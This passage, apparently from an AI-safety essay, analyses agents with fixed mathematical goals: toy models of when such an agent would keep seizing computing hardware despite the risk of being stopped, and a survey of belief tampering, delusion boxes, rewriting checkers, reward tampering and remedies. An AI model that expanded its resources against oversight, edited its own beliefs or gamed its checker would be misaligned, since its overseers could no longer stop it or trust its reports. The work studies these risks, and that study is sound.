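Another comment in the discussion suggested a way to learn about the goal with less computation. People can reason about what the process would output, so an AI as smart as people should be able to as well, perhaps by watching them or asking them questions. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, Christiano's U depends on how a particular human thinks, so human behavior is evidence about it. The AI might learn more about U from an afternoon of conversation than from a year of computation on a supercomputer. The commenter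 wasn't sure that this would work, because the AI would have to draw conclusions about a mathematical object, its own goal, from observations of the physical world, and it was unclear whether the theoretical models of such agents could do this.

### What a calculation is worth

Yudkowsky treated thinking time as a limited resource that an AI can invest. Spending it on improving a plan is an action like any other, and is worthwhile if the expected payoff is high enough. Decision theorists value information in the same way. A piece of information is worth the amount by which the agent expects it to improve its choice, so for a calculation

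V = E[highest EU(a) after the calculation] − highest EU(a) now.

In the earlier example, the agent had credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in two candidate goals and chose plan A, for an expected utility of 0.66. If it could find out which candidate is correct, it would choose plan B in the first case, for a utility of 0.9, and plan A in the second, for 0.8. Its expected utility would then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87, so the full calculation would raise expected utility by 0.87 − 0.66 = 0.21.

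A calculation that cannot change the choice is worth nothing. Plan A is better whenever the credence in the more probable candidate is below about 0.727. If a calculation could only move that credence from 0.7 to 0.68 or 0.72, the agent would choose A either way, and it has no reason to pay for the hardware. On the other hand, V is never negative for a consistent reasoner, because the agent can always ignore the result. (Consistency is a strong assumption here. No standard theory guarantees that an agent with logical uncertainty has sensible expectations about what its own future calculations will show.)

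The drawbacks of acquiring hardware depend on the type of goal. With a world-scoring goal, the side effects directly lower the plan's score, and the agent in this example would accept any that it expects to lower it by less than 0.21. With an answer-only goal, the only drawbacks are things that make a good answer less likely, such as the risk that someone stops the agent before it can give one.

A small model shows how this risk limits acquisition. An agent has to answer a yes-or-no question. It gets 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With its present hardware its error probability is 0.5, and each doubling of the hardware cuts this in half, so after n doublings the error is 0.5^(n+1). Each attempt to double carries a probability r that someone stops the agent, in which case it gets nothing. Its overall chance of success is therefore

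S(n) = (1 − r)^n × (1 − 0.5^(n+1)).

Suppose the agent's current error is e. If it answers now, it expects 1 − e. If it doubles once more and then answers, it expects (1 − r)(1 − e/2). The second number is larger exactly when

e > 2r / (1 + r).

Because the error e only gets smaller, an agent that has no reason to double once has no reason to plan several doublings. With r = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.001998. The error is 0.0039 after 7 doublings and 0.00195 after 8, so the agent stops after 8. With r = 0.000001, the threshold is just under 0.000002, and the agent stops after 18 doublings, when its error is about 0.0000019.

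| Doublings | Hardware, as a multiple of the start | Chance of success, r = 0.001 | Chance of success, r = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50000 | 0.5000000 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.98914 | 0.9960868 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.99009 | 0.9980389 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.99007 | 0.9990144 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 0.98313 | 0.9999792 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 0.98215 | 0.9999801 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 0.98117 | 0.9999800 |

The final amount of hardware is roughly inversely proportional to the risk. An agent that starts with one server stops at 256 servers in the first case and at 262,144 in the second, enough to fill a few large data centers. The last ten doublings raise its chance of success by only about 0.2 percentage points, but that gain outweighs the very small risk. If r is zero, the agent never stops. This is Bostrom's argument about the finished task, in the special case where acquiring hardware costs nothing and always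 helps.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumed error curve, which gives the agent a steady benefit from every doubling. Many mathematical questions aren't like that. Someone who counts primes to find out whether the total is odd or even learns almost nothing until the count is complete. If the error stays at 0.5 until the agent has made K doublings and then drops to zero, the agent should attempt them whenever (1 − r)^K is greater than 0.5. With r = 0.001, this holds for every K up to 692. The observable universe contains about 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter, so an agent that began with a one-kilogram computer and doubled its mass each time would run out after about 176 doublings. The risk that stops an agent with the steady error curve at 256 servers would therefore not stop this one, provided it believed that the calculation would eventually finish. If it was sure that the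 calculation wouldn't finish, it would not attempt even one doubling.

Treating r as constant is also a simplification. Renting the first few hundred servers carries hardly any risk, while seizing a data center would provoke a response. An agent that had already overcome everyone able to stop it would face a much lower r and might resume an expansion it had earlier halted.

Finally, the model assumes that a stopped agent gets nothing. If the agent could submit its best guess first and improve on it later, it would lose only the improvement by being stopped, and it would never turn down a doubling. Giving partial credit for unfinished work would therefore remove the only thing in this model that makes the agent stop doubling.

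### Physical limits and the cost of the goal

How much an agent could gain from the whole universe depends on how hard its goal is to compute. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated the physical limits of computation. A computer's energy limits its speed, and its energy and volume together limit its memory. One kilogram of matter in one liter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. Reaching this limit would mean turning the matter into something like a small piece of the Big Bang, so no one will build a computer that comes close. A large AI data center today performs very roughly 10^21 arithmetic operations per second. In 2002 Lloyd applied similar reasoning to the observable universe and concluded that it can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations since it began.

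Some fixed goals are far below any of these limits. An agent whose goal is to state the sum of 12 and 30 can be wrong only through a malfunction. A second check on separate hardware makes the chance of error tiny, and in the model above an error probability of 10^−15 is too small to justify a risk of even 10^−15. Such an agent still has Bostrom's leftover doubt, but nearly any downside of acting on it outweighs the benefit.

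Perfect chess, the task in Minsky's remark to Drexler, is a much more dangerous goal. The computer scientist John Tromp has estimated that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. A complete table recording whether each is a win, loss or draw would take up about 10^45 bits, far more memory than people have ever made. Physics still allows a table that large, since at one bit per atom it would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the atoms in the Earth. An agent with this goal can foresee that a planetary amount of hardware would let it finish, and can estimate roughly how much it needs.

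Even here, better reasoning can take the place of hardware. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but when Jonathan Schaeffer's group proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw, the proof took only about 10^14 calculations because it could skip nearly all the positions. Before dismantling anything to build computers, an agent that wanted to play perfect chess would therefore have to decide how much effort to put into finding such shortcuts.

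For a third group of goals, such as finding the number of primes below 2^(2^100), brute force is hopeless at any scale. Even if a method needed only as many steps as the cube root of that bound, the step count would have more than 10^29 digits, while Lloyd's limit for the universe has 121 digits. QACI's formula, which ranges over all computable universes, is out of reach in the same way.

Christiano's goal also gives an AI a reason to gather computing power, because two parts of its definition are hard to compute. No general method can find the shortest program that matches a recording, and the person in the simulation has an extremely powerful computer whose calculations are also part of U. The centuries of simulated thinking require much less computation. If 10^15 operations per second are enough to simulate a human brain, which is a common guess, then 300 years of one person's thought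 take about 10^25 operations. A large data center could do this in about three hours, given the right program. An AI might thus find some parts of its goal practical to compute approximately and others impossible.

When a goal is impossible to compute directly, more hardware helps only through abstract reasoning, by letting the agent prove theorems about the definition, find approximations, or build better models of the simulated deliberators in it. The returns are unknown. They might be good for a while and then fall to almost nothing once the agent has settled everything about the deliberators that affects its choices. Or a single unexpected theorem might settle a question that an enormous amount of computing power could not.

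The incentive can remain even when the agent thinks more computing power is unlikely to help. Suppose the agent in the model still has much to learn, with an error of 0.5, and r is 0.001. It gives a small probability q to the hypothesis that another doubling would halve its error, and otherwise expects no benefit. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − 0.001) × (0.5 + 0.25q) is greater than 0.5, which is true for any q above about 0.002, or 1 in 500.

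The agent would also face decisions that more hardware wouldn't settle. In another online discussion, someone considered an AI that has to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The AI might want to convert the Sun into computers, but it has to choose how to do so while still uncertain about the mathematics of the consequences. It might find a new system of inference that is much faster but has a tiny chance of being inconsistent. It might also damage its own hardware by acting at all. The commenter concluded that the AI would have to rely on rules of thumb throughout. Such an agent has no precise curve like the one in the model, and whether it expands or sits still may depend on which rules of thumb it has.

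### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent that wants as much computation as possible also has to decide when to do it. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that an advanced civilization with this aim should gather resources and then wait a very long time before using them. They suggested that astronomers may see no aliens because the aliens are dormant.

Their argument starts from Landauer's principle in physics. Erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T costs at least

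k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers don't have to erase anything in order to calculate, at least in theory, but they do have to erase bits when they correct errors. The background temperature of space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and one joule is enough to erase about 4 × 10^22 bits. As the universe expands, it cools toward a minimum of around 10^−30 degrees. The same joule will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits, so a civilization that saves its energy until then appears to get 10^30 times as much computation from it.

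Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this gain doesn't exist. Today's universe is full of matter far from its most disordered state, and a computer can transfer the disorder it produces to that matter, one bit for one bit. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković had assumed that a computer can get rid of its disorder only by releasing it as heat into the cosmic background, which may be true in the distant future.

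A single gas molecule in a box shows why the temperature cancels out. Someone who knows that the molecule is in the left half can let it push a piston as it spreads into the whole box, which yields k × T × ln 2 of work. Erasing one bit at the same temperature takes exactly that much work, so the bit of order in the gas is enough for one erasure whether the box is hot or cold. Computation is therefore limited by the amount of order available, and waiting does not create more.

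The reply's physics is convincing, and it removes the main reason for a compute-seeking agent to delay. But even if the original argument were correct, it would be little reassurance, because it gave a reason to delay using resources, not collecting them. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an agent that planned to calculate in a trillion years would still have a reason to secure matter and energy now. It would also have to protect them for all that time against anyone who might want them, and if it faced even a small yearly risk of being stopped, it would do better to calculate early.

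Most agents with fixed goals would not care about the total amount of computing they could do. An agent that can finish its calculation with a thousandth of the resources in reach has nothing to gain from making those resources go further. Timing matters only for goals that could use any amount of computing, such as those in the third group above, and only if the agent believes that more computing would still help at that scale.

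### Gallow's doubts about instrumental convergence

The thought experiment is often used to support instrumental convergence, the much broader claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom apply this claim to a superintelligent machine with "almost any final goal", and give the Riemann hypothesis as their example. They write that such a machine would want to take the resources that people depend on. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the broader claim, and some of the objections bear on fixed mathematical goals.

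Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes the claim that resources would be valuable for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Only the second claim predicts what an AI would do. For example, being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because the attempt takes a lot of time and usually fails.

To test that thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that nobody knows what she wants. Her desires assign a number to each possible world, and Gallow draws these numbers at random, independently for each world, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. For every set of desires that favors action A over action B by some amount, there is then an equally likely set that favors B by the same amount. Sia is therefore exactly as likely to prefer A to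 B as B to A, even if A is seizing the data centers and B is leaving them alone. Gallow does find some weaker biases, toward actions that leave less to chance or allow more choices later, and toward keeping one's desires as they are, but no general bias toward acquiring resources or improving one's own thinking.

This result doesn't carry over to an agent with a fixed mathematical goal, because its designers didn't draw the goal at random. An answer-only goal gives the same score to all worlds in which the agent's output is the same, however else they differ, which violates the assumption that the numbers are independent. Mirroring the goal doesn't make the result apply either. The mirror image of an agent that wants to answer a yes-or-no question correctly is one that wants to answer it incorrectly. That agent also expects a score of 0.5 if it guesses and nearly 1 if it works out the answer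 first, so both agents want the hardware.

Gallow discusses an agent that most desires to calculate the digits of π, and warns against assuming that it would want to take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. Whether it would depends on what exactly it desires. An agent that values the activity of calculating may never take a break, but one that wants as many digits as possible by a certain time will take a break whenever doing so yields more digits. Suppose it produces digits at a constant rate and can double that rate by spending some time on new hardware. It will then end up with more digits if the break takes less than half of the remaining time, so it would keep calculating with an hour left but start building with a thousand years left. An answer-only goal is like the second desire because it scores only the output, not the activity of producing it.

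Gallow also argues that nobody can work out by reasoning alone what would be costly to a superintelligence, because a cost is just something the agent doesn't want. This is a good objection when the goal is unknown, but when the goal is answer-only, we know that the costs are whatever makes a high-scoring output less likely. Gallow suggests that an agent might avoid improving its own thinking because it can't predict what it will choose afterwards. But an agent with logical uncertainty would improve its thinking in order to reach an answer that it can't yet predict but expects to be better.

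Extra computing power is valuable to have for nearly any fixed goal that the agent has not yet worked out, but whether the agent would pursue it depends on r, on the returns, on whether it can rent what it would otherwise have to steal, and on any limits that designers have built in. Deadlines can also count against pursuing it. In Gallow's example, an agent has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to enhance its own cognition would only delay the milk. A fixed goal that scored an answer lower for every minute it took would similarly give an agent a reason not to stop to gather computing power.

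World-scoring goals are harder to judge. Christiano's U isn't a random function either, since it comes from a simulated human who would presumably object to converting the solar system into computing hardware. The AI can guess this with little computing power, which gives it a reason not to seize hardware on a large scale. It might still favor a smaller seizure if it expected to make much better decisions afterwards. How far it would go depends on the order in which it learns things. An AI that works out early what people would mind has a reason to hold back, while one still evenly divided between very different candidates for U sees a large value in further calculation and has little idea how much harm, as measured by U, that calculation might do.

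## Tampering with one's own beliefs about the answer

An agent that wants to be surer of the answer can acquire more hardware or write to its own memory. Belief tampering is changing one's stored estimate of the answer without using evidence or valid reasoning. For example, an agent that has worked for a year on a yes-or-no question in mathematics and reached a credence of 0.6 in "yes" could raise that credence to 1 with a single write to memory.

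Such tampering is a form of wireheading, a term that goes back to an experiment on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the reward centers of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The rats neglected their food to keep pressing. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) points out that the analogy with the rat is exact only for AIs that receive a reward signal. An agent with a fixed mathematical goal receives none, so the term applies to it by extension.

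A mathematical goal makes the problem worse in one respect, because the agent can't check its answer by observation. An agent that wants a bridge can look at the river. Its camera may fail, but the bridge still affects what the agent sees, and if it has wrongly convinced itself that the bridge is finished, it will find out when vehicles try to cross. No sensor can detect whether the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is odd or even. The agent has only its own computation and the memory where it keeps the results, and it may be able to alter both. A false belief about the number can conflict only with another calculation, and the agent decides whether to do one.

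Some mathematical answers come with a proof that any number of separate machines can check. Such checking helps with the Riemann hypothesis, but much less with Christiano's U or QACI's formula, where the agent can expect little more than a well-founded estimate.

People have some natural protection against this kind of tampering. In an essay on why animals and AIs might or might not wirehead, Tomasik (2014) notes that nobody can believe something by willpower alone, because the parts of the brain that make decisions have no direct connection to the parts that store beliefs. A person who wants to believe something has to do it indirectly, such as by joining a cult and expecting its members to be persuasive. A program with write access to its own memory can edit its beliefs directly.

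### Three ways to score a plan

Whether an agent would want to tamper depends on what it tries to predict when it compares plans. It might use any of these rules:

- **True-answer scoring:** the agent uses its current beliefs to estimate how well the plan's output will match the true answer.
- **Later-belief scoring:** the agent predicts how well it will *believe* it has done once it has carried out the plan.
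- **Checker scoring:** the agent predicts what a separate checking program will report.

Suppose the agent has to answer a yes-or-no question and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each answer. Honest study would give it the right answer 90% of the time. It could instead overwrite its memory so that it feels certain of "yes", but that answer would be right only 50% of the time. It could also leave its memory alone, guess, and rewrite the checker to approve every answer.

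| Plan | True-answer score | Later-belief score | Checker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, then answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overwrite memory, then answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rewrite the checker, then guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent scored on the true answer studies, one scored on its later belief overwrites its memory, and one scored by a checker rewrites the checker. A checker can also have flaws that the agent can exploit without rewriting it, as some language models have learned to do with the programs that check their proofs. The agent scored on its later belief could also study first and then erase its remaining doubt, but this scores no higher than erasing the doubt at once, so it won't study if studying has any downside.

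Programmers could easily build later-belief scoring by accident. Suppose they store the agent's current estimate of its success in a variable and instruct the planner to choose actions that will make the variable large. An action that writes directly to the variable satisfies this instruction best, even though the instruction sounds like a request for success.

Tomasik similarly distinguishes agents that evaluate an action after taking it from agents that evaluate it beforehand. Both might consider rewriting their own code so that it always reports the maximum reward. The first kind wants a high report and sees the rewrite as the fastest way to get one. The second kind judges the rewrite by its present goals and expects that it would stop working toward them afterwards, so it refuses and takes care not to make such a change by accident. Tomasik calls the distinction crude and the argument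 speculative, but later formal work reached much the same conclusion for idealized agents.

### Honest inquiry and logical induction

Before it studies, the agent in the example can't predict which answer it will come to favor. It thinks study is equally likely to raise its credence in "yes" to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. Its expected credence after study is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as its current credence. Overwriting its memory will predictably raise its credence in "yes" to 1.

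The same is true of the value of a plan. In the earlier example with two candidate goals, finding out which one is correct would change the value of plan A from 0.66 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.66. Honest inquiry can't be expected in advance to raise the estimate for any particular plan, but tampering can. (An agent might also favor an act because it would be good news about the answer, which is a separate problem that needs no change to its memory.)

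Armstrong adapted this rule of probability theory to values, and it has to be adapted again for mathematics. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a reasoner whose probabilities respect every proof is already certain of the output of any computation that finishes. An agent that still has to work out its goal therefore needs a weaker standard for its probabilities.

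Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a criterion for credences in mathematical statements, based on a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's credence in the statement is the share's price. A slow process of deduction proves theorems one after another, while traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program could carry out can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. "Reasonably fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this criterion.

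A logical inductor's beliefs about unfinished computations have several desirable properties. If nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular one being 7. If a program only produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor learns this long before it could run the program on every input. It also never becomes completely certain about statements that nobody can prove or disprove. An agent that simply writes a credence of 1 into its memory has no such basis for that credence.

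Two further theorems concern the inductor's opinion of its own later beliefs. The first, called "no expected net update", is the logical counterpart of the averaging rule:

P_now(φ) ≈ E_now[P_later(φ)],

where φ is a mathematical statement. Roughly, if the price were predictably going to rise, a trader could make money by buying today and selling later. The second, called "self-trust", amounts to

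P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above 0.9, it would now give φ a probability of at least about 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues state the exact theorem with an exception for paradoxical statements, such as one that is true only if the inductor later doubts it.

Requiring self-trust rules out a kind of tampering that the averaging rule allows. Suppose an agent with credence 0.5 in "yes" tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, overwrites its memory so that it becomes certain of "yes" or certain of "no". Its expected later credence in "yes" is still 0.5, so it satisfies the averaging rule. But if it learns in advance that the overwriting will make it certain of "yes", it has no reason to raise its present credence above 0.5. An agent should trust its later beliefs only if it expects to reach them by reasoning.

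Logical induction doesn't itself give an agent a way to guard against tampering. P_later is what the algorithm would calculate, which may differ from what a damaged or edited memory contains. The theorems also hold only as time goes to infinity, so they guarantee nothing about an agent's credence on a particular question at a particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about, which an agent with a hard mathematical goal must do constantly.

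### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined which kinds of agents would deceive themselves if they could. They gave idealized agents modeled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also chooses a program for the box, which converts what the environment sends into what the agent observes. At first the box leaves everything unchanged. They considered four agents that differ mainly in what gives them utility.

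| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, preferably soon | Shows itself the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Doesn't use it consistently |

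The reinforcement learner starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If P is its credence that the box exists and r is the average reward it can earn honestly, using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better whenever P > 1 / (2 − r), so an agent that can honestly earn 0.5 needs a credence of only two-thirds. The goal-seeking agent may need far less, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If honest success takes ten steps and a fake takes three, a credence of 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128, is enough.

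The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because it can't learn anything new from it. Its utility is higher when its initial beliefs gave its whole history of observations a lower probability, and it does best when its observations rule out as many environments as possible. If it programs the box to show a series of sevens, the sevens only confirm that it has a box that follows instructions, since every environment with such a box would have produced them. To narrow the possibilities further, the agent has to observe the real environment. Ring and Orseau made this argument for a version of the agent that already knows how the true environment works, and expected the learning version to approach the same behavior. They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most are not complete proofs.

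In mathematics, the closest thing to an observation is the result that appears in a register when a computation ends. An agent that gets utility when the register contains "proved" is a goal seeker, and writing "proved" there is usually quicker than finding a proof. An agent that gets utility for ruling out possible outputs of the computation gains nothing from a result it wrote itself. But this protection depends on scoring the agent by the probabilities it started with. If the designers scored it by how few possibilities it later considers open, it could raise its score by deleting possibilities from its memory.

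An agent that has overwritten its estimate of a mathematical answer no longer needs a planet's worth of computers to find the answer, but it could still have a reason to defend its memory if its score depends on how long it keeps believing it has succeeded. Ring and Orseau describe a similar incentive in agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the best strategy for a reinforcement learner with a delusion box is exactly the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact, because the learner can have maximum reward for as long as it survives. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

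### Model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy for the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates its utility from the state of the model instead of from the observations. Hibbard gives the example of his two dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about whether the real dogs are happy. Watching a film about happy dogs would not change his beliefs about his own dogs, even though it would change what he sees.

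In one of the paper's two worked examples, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random position. The agent scores 1 point whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it always gets three steps out of four right and has a 50% chance on the other, so its average score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it turns on its delusion box, it can no longer see the switch, and its average score falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof.

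The agent avoids the box because it needs to keep observing a world that changes at random. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model has no further reason to observe. Arithmetic is fully predictable, so an agent with true-answer scoring has a reason to keep its memory accurate only until it has finished the calculation and used the answer. An answer-only agent may not care what happens to its beliefs once it has submitted its output. A world-scoring agent keeps choosing actions based on what it believes U is, so it has a lasting reason to protect that belief.

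A fixed mathematical goal avoids one weakness of Hibbard's approach, in which designers have to describe what they care about and hope that the description matches something in the model the agent learns. A goal like "John Smith is healthy" fails if nothing in the model corresponds to John Smith. When the goal is the output of a program, the program's text specifies exactly which output it is. The agent can still be badly wrong about that output, and Hibbard warned in a 2013 note that an inaccurate model can cause simpler failures than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

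A later analysis, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), separates the state of the world into an inner state and the agent's delusion about it. The agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility function depends only on the inner state, but it has a strong incentive if the function depends on observed reward, because a delusion that fixes the reward at 1 gives the maximum utility. The true output of a fixed computation is like an inner state in that no delusion changes it, but this helps only if the agent's planner refers to the output itself and not to the agent's record of it.

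### The self-modification theorem

An agent that doesn't want to deceive itself today might still change itself into one that does. Hibbard proved that his agent would not do so, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a stronger result. In their model, each action also selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. The agent values a plan by

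E[Σ γ^k × u(history up to step k)], summed over all future steps k,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. They compared three kinds of agents, which differ in which utility function u they use and in how they predict their own future actions.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. Everitt and colleagues proved that its best policy is to switch to a utility function that gives 1 to everything. This yields 1 / (1 − γ), the highest possible total, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Agents with later-belief scoring closely resemble hedonistic agents.

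An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes it will always follow its current policy. It is indifferent to changes in itself because it doesn't see that they will affect what it does. Suppose a faulty program will replace the result of the agent's study with a random answer. The agent still expects to be right 90% of the time, so it sees no reason to stop the program, even though it will actually be right only 50% of the time.

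The main theorem concerns a *realistic* agent, which uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how changes to itself will affect its later actions. If its first policy is optimal, then in the situations that actually arise, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function. The agent may still change itself, but only in ways that do no harm by that standard. Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties.

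Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program types the command, while a realistic one predicts that its future self would then stop trying to win, which is bad according to its current utility function, and so keeps playing. The theorem doesn't rule out the realistic program hacking the chessboard program to send a high reward after a loss, because that changes what the agent observes, not the agent itself.

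The theorem also doesn't cover the case that matters most for a mathematical goal, in which the agent edits its own beliefs about the answer. The model lets the agent change its policy and its utility function, but assumes that its beliefs don't depend on such changes. One can partly get around this by treating a belief edit as a change of policy. If an agent edits its memory to make itself certain that the answer is "yes", it will act accordingly, and a realistic agent would reject that policy if it led to worse answers. But agents in this model also calculate every expected utility exactly, so they would have no uncertain estimate of the answer to tamper with.

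### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues give the most direct treatment of belief tampering in their work on reward tampering. They consider agents whose reward depends on their beliefs about the world. In their example, an agent in a small grid world earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. The pictures increase its reward if the reward depends on what the camera shows, but not if it depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, because the agent knows that it put the pictures there.

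The agent might then tamper with the program that forms its beliefs, which Everitt and colleagues call its predictive model. Even a change made for other reasons can alter which behavior is rewarded. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from one model to the other, a reward function that uses these numbers would reward the opposite behavior.

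Their solution is for the agent to evaluate every plan with the predictive model it has now. In the yes-or-no example, the agent doesn't ask how confident its edited memory will be. It asks what its present way of forming beliefs would conclude from a history in which it edited its memory, and the answer is 0.5. Two versions of this agent behave differently toward their own predictive model:

- An agent that takes into account how a changed model would affect its later choices may have an instrumental incentive to *preserve* its present model.
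- An agent that plans as if its present model will make all its later choices has no instrumental incentive to influence the model at all.

Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, if the reward function wrongly counts some of the agent's belief states as success, the agent can gain by getting into those states.

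Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict observations has a reason to keep track of the agent's progress only if some possible future observation would reveal it. This further condition is particularly hard to meet when the goal is mathematical. The grid-world agent can eventually take the pictures off its lens and see where the diamonds are. But if nothing an agent will ever observe depends on whether a certain number is odd or even, training it to predict its observations gives it no reason to have an accurate belief about that. The designers would have to train it on questions whose answers they can check, and hope that its accuracy carries over to the question they can't check.

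The same difficulty arises when an agent tries to learn a hidden reward function from data. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how strongly each piece of data bears on that reward, and the designers have to specify this in advance. For mathematical goals, the rules of logic supply part of this specification, because a valid proof settles its conclusion, but they don't determine how far an agent should trust an approximate model of Christiano's simulated deliberator.

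### The map-editing objection

Some people doubt that any of these precautions could work. They argue that an AI has access to the world only through its internal map, so its goal can only be a condition on that map. Editing the map would then satisfy the goal as well as anything else, and more easily. On this view, an agent that wireheads has found the best solution to the problem its designers actually gave it.

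An online discussion tested this objection on an imaginary program in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The program contains a complete description of its world, including itself, and its goal is to fill the grid with "paperclips". It searches for a number N that it can prove would lead to many paperclips if returned. When it finds one, it puts N in an output register connected to the rest of the grid and halts.

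A critic replied that the program might instead send out a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, to change the cells where its goal is stored so that the goal counts as achieved. The program's defender answered that such an N doesn't solve the original equation, which is about the number of paperclips in the described world. The description lists the paperclips separately from the cells that store the goal, so the program would reject that N and try the next one. The program wouldn't gain anything from the glider later either, because it acts once and then halts, so it has stopped using its map by the time anything could alter it.

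The reply refutes the claim that every agent must prefer to edit its model of the world. The model can represent both a thing and the agent's record of it, and the agent's goal can refer to the thing rather than the record. This is even clearer for a mathematical goal than for a goal about paperclips, because the text of a computation defines its output without reference to the agent's memory.

But the critic was right that the example is artificial. The program starts with a perfect description of its world and has nothing to learn, whereas a real AI has an incomplete model of the world, in which very different situations can look the same. The program also never changes itself. Its defender suggested that it could return a design for a second AI that does learn and act over time, and that this AI wouldn't wirehead because the first had designed it to affect the world. Another participant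 found this unsatisfying because it leaves the first AI to solve the problem that people had hoped to understand.

The reply may not fully cover QACI. Its AI is also supposed to return one action, but it has to calculate for a long time first. If it chooses which calculations to run and what to store, it is already taking many actions inside its own computer. A part of the program that earned credit for reporting promising results could benefit from corrupting them, even though the whole system acts on the outside world only once.

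### What remains unproved for learned, bounded agents

The theorems apply to agents whose designers wrote down the rule for scoring plans. Developers who train a neural network reward its behavior but don't choose how it will score plans, if it plans at all. In the table above, all three rules give honest study a score of 0.9. If study is the only option in training that reliably succeeds, agents with any of the three rules will behave alike until one of them finds a way to edit its memory or the checker. The results above don't establish which rule, if any, such training produces.

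A learning program can also tamper without planning to. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated the worth of each numerically. One new rule soon rose to nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it only looked for valuable discoveries by other rules and added its own name to the credits. The rule contained no representation of what a rating was, but Eurisko's scoring method favored it anyway.

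*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn by training, in settings where the agent can influence every source of feedback. The agent asks for approval of one action but carries out another, chosen independently, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't earn credit for doing so. The paper shows that this method gives the right incentives for a broad class of corruptions, both during learning and at the end of it, and tests it in complex 3D environments. But the method only protects feedback given by an overseer. With a hard mathematical goal, the overseer may not know the answer either, and the method doesn't address an agent that edits its own estimate.

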